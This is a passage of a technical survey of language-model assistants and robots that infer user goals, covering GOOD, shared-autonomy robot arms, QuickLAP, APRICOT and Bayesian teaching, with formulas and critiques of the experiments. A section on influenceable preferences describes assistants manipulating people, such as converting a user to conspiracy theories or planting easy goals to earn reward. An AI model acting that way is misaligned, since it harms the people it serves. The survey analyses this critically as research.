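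The program estimates the win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a rate. With w win points and l loss points, the distribution is Beta(w + 1, l + 1), with mean (w + 1) / (w + l + 2). The program treats a list as certain if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. Three straight wins, worth six win points, give a mean of 7/8, or 0.875, which is enough. A list with one loss needs eight wins. The variance limit has no effect at these settings, because any list with a mean of at least 0.85 has a variance below 0.017.

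### What the win rates measure

The Beta distribution describes how often the language model would prefer one list to the others. Running more comparisons narrows the distribution even if the shopper says nothing new. A posterior should change only in response to new evidence about the shopper, and it should count each remark once. In GOOD, every comparison uses the whole conversation, so an early remark can add to a list's score repeatedly.

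Ties show the difference most clearly. Suppose a list with lemon frosting and a list with chocolate frosting both seem likely. If a tie is worth one win point, five ties without a loss give each list a mean of 6/7 (0.857), and the program labels both certain. Two incompatible lists can't each have a posterior of 0.857. The labels make more sense for compatible lists, such as "cake ingredients" and "vanilla cake for 12", but Bayes' rule for rival hypotheses doesn't apply to those.

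Another difficulty is that the comparison prompt uses the word "representative". A detailed list of goals may seem more representative than a short one that leaves most of the cake unspecified, even though adding a goal to a list can never make it more probable that the shopper wants everything on it.

GOOD also has no rule for deciding whether a question is worth the shopper's time. The language model makes that decision, with the win rates included in its prompt.

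### The 2024 version: role-playing each goal

An earlier version was closer to Bayes' rule. Ma, Qu and colleagues first presented it at a 2024 workshop and describe it in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025). For each goal, the program had a language model role-play a person with that goal, and used the probability the model gave to the user's actual words as the likelihood.

Suppose the goals are "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", and the user says "I'd like something sweet". A user who wants cocoa is more likely to say this, so the probability of cocoa rises. Choudhury and colleagues recommend this guess-first order. The current version of GOOD is closer to the answer-first order, because it has the language model judge directly which list of goals fits the conversation.

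The program also scores the user's words under an "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model role-plays a person without any stated goal. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing", the sentence may be more probable under the Unspecified Goal than under cocoa or noodles, and the program then prompts the language model for new goals. This is a useful warning that the list of goals is incomplete, though it doesn't estimate how many are missing, as some robot systems try to do. The warning can also fail to trigger. If "I want iced tea" is on the list, the sentence will be probable enough under that goal that the program won't look for others, even if the user wants sorbet.

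The researchers needed an open model to read token probabilities, and they used Llama 3. Pairwise comparisons work with any model, and Ma and colleagues cite evidence that language models make these judgments more reliably than other kinds. The open-universe game came after the role-playing method, in an August 2025 version by Ma, Qu and colleagues, *Open-Universe Assistance Games*.

### When the true goal is missing

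Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step by itself on 30 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, they took the five answers to each question and rephrased each answer four times, making 20 candidate "goals". A method succeeded if it ranked any version of the correct answer first. In the other condition, a language model generated ten candidates from the question, with no guarantee that any of them was correct. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, as a percentage:

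| Method | Correct answer supplied | Candidates generated |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 100.0 | 33.3 |
| Pick the likeliest, GPT-5.4-mini | 58.9 | 32.2 |
| Pick the likeliest, GPT-4.1-mini | 63.3 | 34.4 |
| State probabilities for all, GPT-5.4-mini | 61.1 | 26.7 |
| State probabilities for all, GPT-4.1-mini | 55.6 | 33.3 |
| Answer from the full question | not applicable | 36.7 |
| Answer from a summary of the question | not applicable | 33.3 |

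Pairwise comparison was far better than the other methods when the correct answer was among the candidates, but this advantage disappeared when the language model had to generate the candidates. Answering the question directly, without candidates, did slightly better, though the difference amounts to only one question in 30.

The accuracy figures alone don't show why accuracy was lower in the second condition. The ten candidates may have included the right answer in only a third of cases, or they may have included it more often but the comparisons favored another candidate. Missing candidates are the more plausible explanation, because accuracy in the first condition was perfect. In conversation, GOOD can propose more goals after each reply, so it should be more likely to include the right one than in a single attempt. But a goal that the language model never proposes can't be selected, and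 its absence also affects whether the assistant has reason to defer.

The test has only 30 questions, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 90%. It is also only loosely related to preferences, because the questions had correct answers that didn't depend on what anyone wanted.

The role-playing version had done well on a similar test, with an accuracy of 94.4% using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 88.3% using the 70-billion-parameter model. Adding the Unspecified Goal lowered each model's accuracy by less than two percentage points. However, the test was easier than it looks, because the "utterance" the program scored was the text of the correct answer, and some candidate goals were paraphrases of that text. A model could succeed by recognising a paraphrase without inferring anything about a speaker.

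### Shopping, housework and code

The main experiments tested GOOD on whole tasks. The grocery assistant and a simulated household robot were each tested with ten user profiles. A coding assistant wrote Python functions for ten other profiles and fixed five problems from existing software projects. GPT-4o-mini played the users, following the profiles. Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with an assistant that read the full conversation and one that read only a summary.

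In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both alternatives on task performance. The researchers tried seven configurations of GOOD but only one of each alternative, so chance alone would tend to favor GOOD's best result. GOOD also cost slightly more per round and usually took more rounds. Its performance lead was larger in housework and coding than in shopping, where many different baskets can suit the same person.

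Language models scored the results, and some of their scoring rules are questionable. One shopper, Zoe, is allergic to nuts, but a single forbidden item reduces only one part of the score, so a basket with everything she needs plus a bag of almonds would receive 8 out of 10. Another shopper, Ben, is allergic only to gluten, but his scoring rules also forbid peanuts, tree nuts and soy. An assistant that learned Ben's preferences perfectly could therefore lose points for buying something he would enjoy. The conversation score includes marks for how naturally, clearly and consistently the simulated user spoke, so it partly measures GPT-4o-mini's performance.

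Ma and colleagues also recruited people through Prolific to rate a smaller set of results, all from runs with GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows the scores for the final baskets and the robot's actions as percentages. "GOOD, prompted" is a simpler variant in which the language model picks the best list directly, without win rates.

| Task and method | People | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, full conversation | 65.1 | 76.2 |
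| Shopping, GOOD with win rates | 74.8 | 81.6 |
| Shopping, GOOD, prompted | 76.8 | 83.8 |
| Robot, full conversation | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| Robot, GOOD with win rates | 63.5 | 75.9 |
| Robot, GOOD, prompted | 61.9 | 48.1 |

The researchers report correlations between people and the judge of 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the robot. Each correlation is based on only three averages, too few to establish that the judge is a good substitute for people. On the robot tasks, the judge's scores for the two versions of GOOD differed by 28 points, while people saw almost no difference between them.

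People clearly preferred GOOD to the assistant that read the full conversation. The evidence for the 2024 version was weaker. In that study, 13 people rated the shopping results and 19 rated the robot results, and neither group's ratings showed a significant improvement over a system that kept no goals. But the newer ratings don't show a clear benefit from the win rates, because the prompted variant did about as well. Most of the improvement seems to come from keeping a written list of goals.

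A separate score measured interpretability, or how easily the judge could trace each action to the system's stated goals. GOOD scored far higher, but the judge was instructed to treat missing goal reasoning as a failure, and the alternatives displayed no such reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is "expected by design". The score also doesn't establish that the displayed goals caused the actions, since the language model that chose the actions also read the conversation. A visible list of goals could still help users catch mistakes, and the researchers suggest studying this with real people.

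### Goals that change during the conversation

GOOD's experiments don't test changing goals. Each simulated user had a fixed profile and was instructed not to reveal everything at once, so their preferences came out gradually. Handling a change of mind is a different problem, because it makes some of the earlier evidence out of date.

Suppose an assistant is 99.9% sure that a shopper wants vanilla, and the shopper then makes a remark that is 20 times as probable if they want chocolate. If preferences can't change, the probability of chocolate rises only to 2%. If the shopper has a 5% chance of switching between the two flavours before each remark, it rises to 52%. In an open-universe assistance game, the transition function specifies this switching probability. GOOD has no such probability and relies on the language model to determine whether a new remark overrides an old one.

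People may also form a preference only because the assistant has raised the subject. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its neckline and material. Participants could state a preference or first ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. The study counted any stated preference as a success, so it can't show how firmly people held these preferences or whether a different example would have led to another answer.

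The same researchers built a simulated shopper whose set of known preferences starts small and grows when the assistant gives the right kind of help. When given the complete preferences at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time. After five turns with the simulated shopper, it did so only 27.6% of the time, and none of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any product category. Some failures occurred because the shopper had learned too little to recognise the right item in the final list. The shopper's preferences never shrink or reverse, so the test covers only part of what an open-universe game allows.

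Questions can also affect how carefully people check the result. GOOD asks the user to confirm the basket before it buys, which works only if the user notices mistakes. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people prepared recommendations, two thirds of which broke a stated requirement. Half of the participants first answered two clarifying questions. They spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted 52% of the flawed ones unchanged, compared with 39% in the group that answered no questions. They also accepted more of the correct ones, 76% compared with 61%. The effect was strongest for flaws in parts of the decision that a question had covered. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations with those flaws and 43% of recommendations with flaws elsewhere.

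In both groups, people accepted correct recommendations only about one and a half times as often as flawed ones, so a user's final acceptance is fairly weak evidence that the assistant has understood. If an assistant asks about frosting and then buys one containing dairy, the user may be less likely to point out the mistake than if the assistant had never asked.

### Deleting goals that seem unsafe

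GOOD prompts the language model to remove lists that have become "irrelevant, unreasonable, or unsafe". The comparison prompt similarly requires the likelier list to contain nothing dangerous to the person. Both prompts mix the question of whether the person wants something with the question of whether the assistant should help them get it. As a result, the values of the designer, or of whoever trained the language model, affect what the assistant believes about the person.

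Suppose a shopper wants to make steak tartare, and the language model deletes that goal from the hypothesis set because raw beef is risky. The shopper asks for lean beef, capers and eggs. Burgers may be the best remaining explanation, so the assistant buys minced beef meant for cooking. The shopper eats it raw, which is more dangerous than eating the cut a butcher would have recommended. An assistant that kept the goal could have warned the shopper, suggested a safer cut or declined to help.

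Deleting the goal stops GOOD from pursuing it, because the action step works directly from the lists. But a separate rule about which actions are allowed would give the same protection without distorting the inference.

### Which preferences should count

If the assistant can change what someone wants, better inference doesn't determine which of the person's preferences it should serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse decision problems in which the assistant's actions can change a person's reward function. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Even inferring both preferences perfectly would not determine which one the assistant should follow.

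Carroll and colleagues examine several answers, including these three:

- Score each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a believer. Showing them costs 100 points the first time and earns 100 each time after that, so an assistant that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.
- Score everything by the person's initial preferences. This can lock someone into views they would have outgrown. It can also backfire, as with Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The assistant would push him into it and keep him there.
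- Score everything by the person's final preferences. This gives the assistant the most freedom to manipulate, because the original objections no longer count.

The open-universe assistance game takes the first approach, since its reward counts whichever goals are current. An assistant trained to maximise that reward could do well by suggesting candles, sprinkles and paper plates, because each suggestion the shopper accepts becomes a new goal that is easy to satisfy. GOOD has little incentive to do this because it was not trained on this reward and picks actions by prompting a language model with the goals that currently seem likely. Its questions can still change what people want, a possibility that Ma and colleagues mentioned as future work in the 2024 version.

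Having the assistant plan less far ahead removes some of its incentives to influence people, but not all. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and does harm later. Their most cautious proposal allows a behaviour only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction under every preference they could come to have. Selling candles fails this test if the shopper might come to regret the expense. In many of their examples, only inaction passes. These results assume that the assistant knows all the possible preferences and exactly how its actions change them, so even a perfect posterior would not settle how the assistant should act.

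## Robots that combine language-model guesses with physical evidence

GOOD learns about a person only through conversation. Someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick or takes the wheel of a partly automated car also gives evidence through their movements. A movement shows where the person is heading but not why, which a remark often explains without giving the details. Two systems from 2026 combine a language model's guesses with evidence from such movements. An earlier system, APRICOT (2024), combined such guesses with examples of how a person had filled a fridge.

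### A robot arm with two drivers

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control the same machine together. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* applies this to a robot arm that helps with kitchen jobs such as opening an oven. Earlier systems usually needed a designer to list the goals in advance. In this system, a language model reads a description of the scene and the goals the person has already completed or rejected, then proposes possible next goals.

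The researchers use a particle filter, as OPEN does for its imaginary readers, but here each particle is a possible goal made up of an action and an object. The system sends the language model the same prompt many times, merges proposals that differ only in wording, and sets each goal's initial weight to its share of the proposals. It draws up new lists of goals as the task goes on, so "put food in the oven" can appear once the oven is open.

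To decide how many proposals are enough, the program estimates coverage, the probability that another proposal would repeat a goal already on the list:

coverage = 1 − f₁ / n

Here n is the number of proposals so far, and f₁ is the number of goals proposed exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists also use to judge how many species they have yet to see. If many goals have been proposed only once, there are probably others that have not been proposed yet. The program stops when estimated coverage reaches 0.95.

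Suppose the first 20 proposals are as follows:

| Goal | Times proposed |
|---|---|
| Open the oven | 9 |
| Pick up the sponge | 6 |
| Pour the coffee | 3 |
| Open the drawer | 1 |
| Clean the plate | 1 |

Two goals have come up only once, so coverage is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90 and the program continues. If the next proposal is "open the drawer", the plate is the only goal that has come up just once, so coverage rises to 1 − 1/21, or about 0.952, and the program stops. It then drops the plate and gives the other four goals weights of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10.

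### What the coverage estimate covers

The proposals come from the language model, so the estimate describes how likely the model is to return a goal we already have if we send the same prompt again. A goal that the model never proposes adds nothing to f₁, however many people might want it.

The researchers mention putting a sponge in the microwave as a valid but unlikely goal. Some people do this to disinfect sponges. If all 200 proposals concern wiping the plate or rinsing the sponge, estimated coverage is 100%, yet the microwave goal has a prior of zero. A model with a narrow range of guesses also reaches an estimated coverage of 0.95 sooner than one with a wide range, so narrow guessing can be mistaken for good coverage.

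The estimate can be poor even as a description of the language model. Before the twentieth proposal, a single goal that has come up only once keeps estimated coverage below 95%, so the program can stop only when every goal proposed so far has come up at least twice. Two identical proposals at the start meet that condition, and the published rule sets no minimum number of proposals. If the model proposes opening the oven 60% of the time, the first two proposals will both be the oven in 36% of runs. The program would then stop with one goal and an estimated coverage of 100%, when the true coverage is 60%.

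*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound for the Good–Turing estimate. With 20 samples and 95% confidence, the bound is greater than 1, so it is uninformative for a quantity between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.05 takes more than 10,000 samples. Typical errors are much smaller than the bound. However, the bound also assumes a sample size fixed in advance, and the robot stops sampling as soon as the estimate looks good enough.

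Small samples are a practical problem too. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, grouped language models' answers by meaning and found that the usual calculation understates how varied the answers are when samples are small. Under a simple assumption about how common different answers are, they expect ten samples to miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four meanings. Their correction, which builds on the same Good–Turing formula, came closer to the variety found in 100 samples, though it still measures only the variety in what the model would say.

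### Updating on the joystick

Evidence about the person enters through the joystick. For each goal, a short program written by the language model works out how the robot would move to achieve it. The robot then compares that movement with the person's input:

P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β (cos(a, a_θ) + 1))

Here a is the joystick input and a_θ is the robot's own movement for goal θ. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

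Suppose β is 1 and the person steers towards the coffee pot, with cosines of 0.9 for the coffee, 0.2 for the sponge, −0.3 for the oven and −0.5 for the drawer. The probability of the coffee rises from 0.15 to 0.33 after one update, 0.75 after three and 0.87 after four. The person's movements have then made the coffee more probable than the language model's first choice.

The robot uses the joystick input rather than the arm's path, so it avoids counting its own help as evidence. The do-operator prevents the same mistake in CLIPS. The robot can still count the person's evidence more than once, because the researchers smooth the input by averaging it over one second but update at every time step, so successive updates share much of the same input. Capping every weight at 0.95 limits the resulting overconfidence.

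Joystick input can also show that the true goal is not on the list. If the input points more than 90 degrees away from the movement for every listed goal, the robot selects none of them and passes that result to the language model before it proposes goals again. The test misses any unlisted goal that lies in roughly the same direction as a listed one. For example, if the oven is listed but the microwave beside it is not, someone carrying a sponge to the microwave would appear to be heading for the oven.

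### Help that the person can overpower

By default, the person has full control. Once a goal's weight exceeds 0.8, the robot begins to help, and the arm's movement becomes 90% the person's input and 10% the robot's. Only the person opens and closes the gripper. They can reject the robot's guess by continuing to steer. The robot never asks a question, and it does not calculate whether helping is worth the risk of being wrong.

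The person keeps 90% of the control even when a weight reaches the cap, so their share does not depend on the robot being unsure. By contrast, the robot in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) can take full control. It infers the goal from the operator's gaze and the arm's motion, and continuously adjusts its autonomy according to the entropy of its beliefs. This avoids a sudden change at a threshold, but the operator can lose much more control when the robot is confident but wrong.

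Twelve people tested the particle filter in three scenes, with 90 seconds for each task. The researchers compared it with three alternatives:

- plain joystick control;
- SAPS, which blends the person's input with the actions of a large pretrained robot model, and which participants told their goal aloud;
- CASPER, which also guesses the goal with a pretrained model but then carries out the whole task itself.

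In the two scenes for which the robots had suitable skills or training, the particle filter succeeded more often and took less time than SAPS and CASPER. Its goal predictions were also more accurate than CASPER's. Its success rate and total time were similar to those of plain joystick control, but participants spent less time steering. In the third scene, the robot started with no skills. It recorded how participants did each task, and the language model used these recordings to write and improve programs for the robot. By the third attempt, every task succeeded, compared with about 67% for SAPS.

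Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the particle filter, and the other preferred the plain joystick. Some complained that SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and that CASPER kept interrupting with wrong guesses. These complaints suggest that participants liked the particle filter partly because it interfered so little. The study did not test the method with a fixed list of goals, or with equal starting weights, so it doesn't show how much the language model's frequencies contributed.

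### QuickLAP: a remark and a turn of the wheel

The particle filter chooses among separate goals. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead learns weights on features, such as distance from traffic cones, distance from puddles and position in the lane.

Suppose a partly automated car is heading too close to a cone. The driver swerves around it, through a puddle, and says "Stay away from that thing." If the car learns from the swerve alone, it will raise the weight on avoiding cones, but it will also lower the weight on avoiding puddles because the driver went through one. The remark can correct this if the car works out what the driver meant by "that thing."

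QuickLAP prompts GPT-4o twice. The first reply is a mask, which marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the remark. The second gives a proposed change μ in each feature's weight and a confidence m between 0 and 1. The explicit layer then updates each weight:

new θᵢ = θᵢ + (σᵢ² ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢ σᵢ² + 1)

- ΔΦᵢ is how much the driver's correction changed feature i, compared with the path that the robot had planned.
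- σᵢ is the assumed error in the language model's proposal. It equals k(1 − mᵢ) / (mᵢ + 0.001), so high confidence makes it small.
- Λᵢ sets how firmly the prior holds the weight in place. The mask determines it.

The formula comes from multiplying three probabilities: a Boltzmann likelihood for the driver's correction, a likelihood that treats the proposed change as a noisy reading of the change the driver wants, and a normal prior centered on the current weight. The new weight is the value at which the resulting posterior is highest.

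With the settings that the preprint *QuickLAP* (2025) reports for its driving tests, Λ is about 1 for a relevant feature, and the formula becomes a weighted average of the physical change ΔΦ and the proposed change μ. For an irrelevant feature, Λ is about a million, so the feature's weight hardly changes.

In the example, suppose the swerve raises the cone feature by 0.2 and lowers the puddle feature by 0.1. The mask marks only the cone as relevant, and the language model proposes a change of 1 with a confidence of 0.9. The weight on cones rises by 0.99, while the weight on puddles barely changes.

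### When the stated confidence is wrong

The formula takes the language model's confidence as given. The table shows how the weight on cones would change after the same swerve if the language model understood the remark and proposed +1, or misread it and proposed −1, with k = 1.2 as in the driving tests.

| Stated confidence | Share given to the remark | Change if understood | Change if misread |
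|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | +0.23 | +0.15 |
| 0.5 | 41% | +0.53 | −0.29 |
| 0.9 | 98% | +0.99 | −0.98 |

If the confidence is too low, the robot learns little more than it would from the wheel alone. If it is too high, one misunderstanding can outweigh a correct turn of the wheel and make the car drive closer to cones. A conflict between the turn and the remark suggests that something has gone wrong, but the formula does not give the remark less weight as a result. A fuller Bayesian model would treat the language model's reliability as another unknown and lower its estimate of that reliability after such a conflict.

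A cap limits the damage by holding the proposed change to at most five times the physical change, which is why the example uses 1 for a swerve of 0.2. The cap also means a remark has no effect on a feature the correction left unchanged. If a driver brakes and adds "and keep out of puddles" when there are none nearby, the car learns nothing about puddles.

If the mask wrongly marks a feature as irrelevant, the driver's correction barely affects that feature's weight. Taken literally, the formula also gives the mask no effect when the stated confidence is exactly 1, because σ is then zero and the weight changes by the full μ. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a softer mask when learning from whole demonstrations. It penalises the reward model during training for relying on features marked as irrelevant but does not delete them, which makes errors in the mask less harmful.

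The method also counts some evidence twice. GPT-4o's input includes how the correction changed each feature and the weights after an update from the correction alone. Its proposal therefore already reflects the driver's movement, but the formula adds the movement again as separate evidence. When the researchers hid this information from GPT-4o, errors rose considerably, since "Be careful" is hard to interpret without knowing what the driver had just avoided.

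Abi Nader and colleagues assume the confidences are reasonably calibrated and leave tests with deliberately altered confidences to future work. Jhang's finding that stated probabilities cluster at the extremes is relevant because, at those values, the formula's result depends almost entirely on one of the two sources.

### Simulated drivers and real ones

The researchers ran 600 driving simulations with a program playing the driver. They measured the error in the relative importance of the learned weights, ignoring their overall size. The table shows the error after four corrections, averaged over six remarks. "Steering with mask" uses the language model only to decide which features are relevant.

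| Scene | Steering only | Steering with mask | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Several of each, four lanes | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction in error of over 70%. Compared with using steering only, the error fell by that much in the first two scenes, but by about 23% and 35% in the more crowded ones. In a separate simulation with a robot arm, it fell by 56%. Vague remarks also reduced the error, but less than specific ones did. Across the driving scenes, the average error was 0.28 with "Be careful" and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone", compared with about 0.51 for steering only.

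In these simulations, the language model's proposals did about as well alone as when combined with the steering. A pilot with the robot arm and 12 expert users showed the same pattern. The best evidence for combining the two sources comes from a study of 15 non-experts at a simulated car's steering wheel, where errors averaged 0.46 with QuickLAP, 0.57 with the proposals alone and 0.58 with steering alone. The non-experts often said things like "move to the right lane", which matches no feature in the program.

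In the same three scenes, QuickLAP's average error was 0.21 with simulated drivers, less than half its error with real ones, so tests with simulated drivers can greatly overstate its accuracy. Participants ranked QuickLAP above both alternatives and found it easier to understand than steering alone, but its average rating for understandability was only 3.8 out of 7. They didn't find it significantly easier to use or more predictable. The researchers had shown them which driving style to teach, so the study measured how well they could pass on a given preference, not how well QuickLAP learned their own.

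QuickLAP does not act differently when it is unsure. The car plans its route using only the best estimate of the weights, and each update starts from the same prior spread, however many corrections came before. The system therefore keeps no record of how much it has learned and has no basis for asking a question or slowing down. Recording the driver's remark, transcribing it and running both prompts takes about three to six seconds, so the driver has to avoid immediate danger by steering, which takes effect at once, and the learning helps only with the next cone.

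### APRICOT: asking before acting

In *APRICOT*, Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024) built a robot that puts groceries in a fridge. A person shows it two examples of a fridge before and after unpacking. GPT-4 then proposes preferences that fit both examples, such as "fruit on the top shelf, but large fruit at the bottom". The system keeps five and gives each a prior of 0.2.

Another language model writes two yes-or-no questions for each pair of candidates, 20 in all. GPT-3.5 simulates a user with each preference, and the program turns GPT-3.5's scores for "yes" and "no" into probabilities, which it uses as the likelihoods. The program asks the question with the highest expected information gain, as BED-LLM does, and updates the weights of the five candidates by Bayes' rule.

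APRICOT's stopping rule is closer to the assistance game than BED-LLM's is. The program makes a plan for each candidate preference and estimates the share of items that each plan would place acceptably under each candidate. It stops asking questions when some plan's share is expected to fall at most 0.07 short of the share achieved by the best available plan for each preference. The robot can therefore stop without knowing whether fruit belongs on the left or the right of a shelf if one plan satisfies both preferences.

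The threshold is fairly loose. Suppose a plan suits four of the five candidates perfectly but would misplace two of six items under the fifth, which has probability 0.2. The plan's expected shortfall is 0.2 × 2/6, or about 0.067, which is below the threshold, so the robot acts without asking. If the fifth candidate is correct, the robot puts a third of the groceries in the wrong place.

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on such losses if the five candidates include one equivalent to the true preference. The proof also assumes that this candidate's probability never falls below its starting value as long as it predicts the person's answers. This assumption can fail when answers are probabilistic. If the true candidate gives the person's "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the other four give it 0.9, the true candidate's probability drops from 0.20 to 0.14, even though it predicted the answer correctly.

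The researchers tested the questions on 100 simulated cases, with a language model playing the user:

| Method | Correct preference | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the examples, no questions | 35% | 0 |
| Language model asks and decides | 39% | about 7.7 |
| Language model asks, then picks from the same five candidates | 43% | about 4.0 |
| APRICOT | 58% | 2.15 |

The third method had the same candidates as APRICOT, so the 15-point difference comes from how the two systems asked questions and used the answers. The models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes in all four versions.

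Wang and colleagues also traced the cause of each of APRICOT's 42 failures. In 11 cases, the true preference was not among the five candidates. In nine, the simulated user answered a question incorrectly, and in six, the model predicting the answers was wrong. Another eight came from disagreements about categories, such as whether a tomato is a fruit. The rest came from errors in scoring plans or reading the examples. On the more complex types of preference, asking more questions sometimes lowered accuracy, because each answer was another chance for an error.

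The researchers ran nine scenarios on a real robot and report 56% accuracy in identifying the preference, although their individual results show six correct out of nine. In two of the three failures, the robot rated its plan good enough and asked no questions. The planner scored better on other measures, placing 89% of items in the hardest scenarios as the preference required, but this refers to the preference APRICOT had inferred, whether or not it was the true one.

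All the questions come before the robot starts work, and the paper describes no way for the person to reject the plan. The person can move things while the robot is working. In one test, someone moved the drinks to another part of the shelf, and the robot changed its plan to put the next drink with them. But the robot treats the move as a change in the fridge and doesn't update its beliefs about the person. If someone moves a carton because the robot put it in the wrong place, the robot can't learn from the correction.

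## Flight recommendations: whether the language model can do the updating itself

OPEN, APRICOT and QuickLAP all leave the Bayesian update to a program outside the language model. A language model could instead do the updating itself, by reading a person's past choices and adjusting its next suggestion. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with flight recommendations, a task simple enough for a program to calculate the correct beliefs exactly, and then trained language models to imitate that program.

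### Five rounds, three flights, four features

In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights and recommends one. The user then says which flight they wanted. Each flight has four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

The user is a small program that gives each of four features a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. For price, −1 means a strong preference for cheap flights and 1 a strong preference for expensive ones. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, leaving out the one who is indifferent to everything. Each user always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum of features.

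The standard of comparison is an explicit layer that starts with equal probability on all 624 users. Its likelihood is 1 for users whose weights would lead to the observed choice and 0 for the rest, so each choice rules out the users who would have chosen differently. In the paper's illustration, the user picks a four-hour non-stop flight for $750 over a ten-hour flight with two stops for $100. This rules out users who care only about low prices, but leaves users who like short flights, users who dislike stops and even users who prefer higher prices. The layer then averages the remaining users' weights and recommends the flight that scores highest under that average.

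After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights. The Bayesian program picked the user's favourite 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

A system could score higher than these figures, although Qiu and colleagues treat them as the best that any system could achieve. Suppose three flights differ only in price, and the program gives 60% probability to a mild preference for cheap flights (a weight of −0.5 on price) and 40% to a strong preference for expensive ones (a weight of 1). The average weight is 0.1, so the program recommends the most expensive flight, although the user would more probably pick the cheapest. The program maximises expected value, as an assistant in an assistance game should, but the test measures only how often its recommendation matches the user's choice.

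### What untrained models did with the evidence

Most of the eight language models hardly learned from the user's choices. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 37% after both the first round and the fifth. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 did best, rising from 45% to 58%, but the Bayesian program scored that after one round. People who took the assistant's role improved from 39% to 47%. All eight models are now old, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how models trained to reason at length would do.

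Prompting Gemma to think step by step did not help. Neither did replacing the descriptions with numbers or extending the conversation to 30 rounds.

Gemma also had trouble choosing a flight when it was told the user's preferences. Its accuracy was still just 38% when the researchers put the Bayesian program's conclusions about the user in the prompt. They also asked models to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, and had a program pick the flight from those ratings. This raised Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 48% and Gemini's from 51% to 57%. Similarly, the OPEN study had found that weights learned from readers' answers predicted their choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers.

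### Training on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small open models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version, which they call oracle teaching, the assistant in those conversations always recommends the flight the user wants. In the other, Bayesian teaching, it gives the Bayesian program's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds.

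The table shows percentage accuracy after five rounds. All the training used flights, so the hotel and shopping rows measure how well the skill transferred. The last column gives the Bayesian program's score for flights and hotels. The shopping task has no exact Bayesian program, so its last column gives the score of the same model trained directly on shopping.

| Task and model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching | Comparison |
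|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma 2 | 37 | 61 | 76 | 81 |
| Flights, Llama 3 | 38 | 62 | 75 | 81 |
| Flights, Qwen2.5 | 37 | 53 | 68 | 81 |
| Hotels, Gemma 2 | 37 | 53 | 66 | 81 |
| Hotels, Llama 3 | 41 | 56 | 65 | 81 |
| Hotels, Qwen2.5 | 36 | 48 | 59 | 81 |
| Shopping, Gemma 2 | 54 | 61 | 73 | 84 |
| Shopping, Llama 3 | 59 | 63 | 70 | 82 |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5 | 43 | 66 | 69 | 81 |

A likely reason the model learns more from a teacher who makes mistakes is that the true answer often depends on something the conversation has not yet revealed. If 60% of the users who fit the evidence would pick flight A and 40% flight B, a model taught by the oracle sees A in some conversations and B in others, with nothing to explain the difference. The Bayesian program recommends the same flight every time, based on the evidence. The noise in oracle teaching should matter less with more data, but Qiu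 and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added conversations, so it may not be the whole explanation.

The experiments ruled out two simpler explanations. Mistakes in the training data don't help by themselves, since a model trained on true answers with 40% random errors scored only 45%. The uniform prior, which happened to match the simulated users, was not essential either. The trained model scored 71% when the teaching program started from Gemma's own prior, and 66% when it started from a prior deliberately opposed to Gemma's.

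The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with four numerical features. Shopping is a harder test of transfer because it uses real product descriptions, and a user might want, for example, a machine-washable shirt in size XL. The gains in shopping were smaller except for Qwen2.5, which gained about as much with oracle teaching.

### Real travellers

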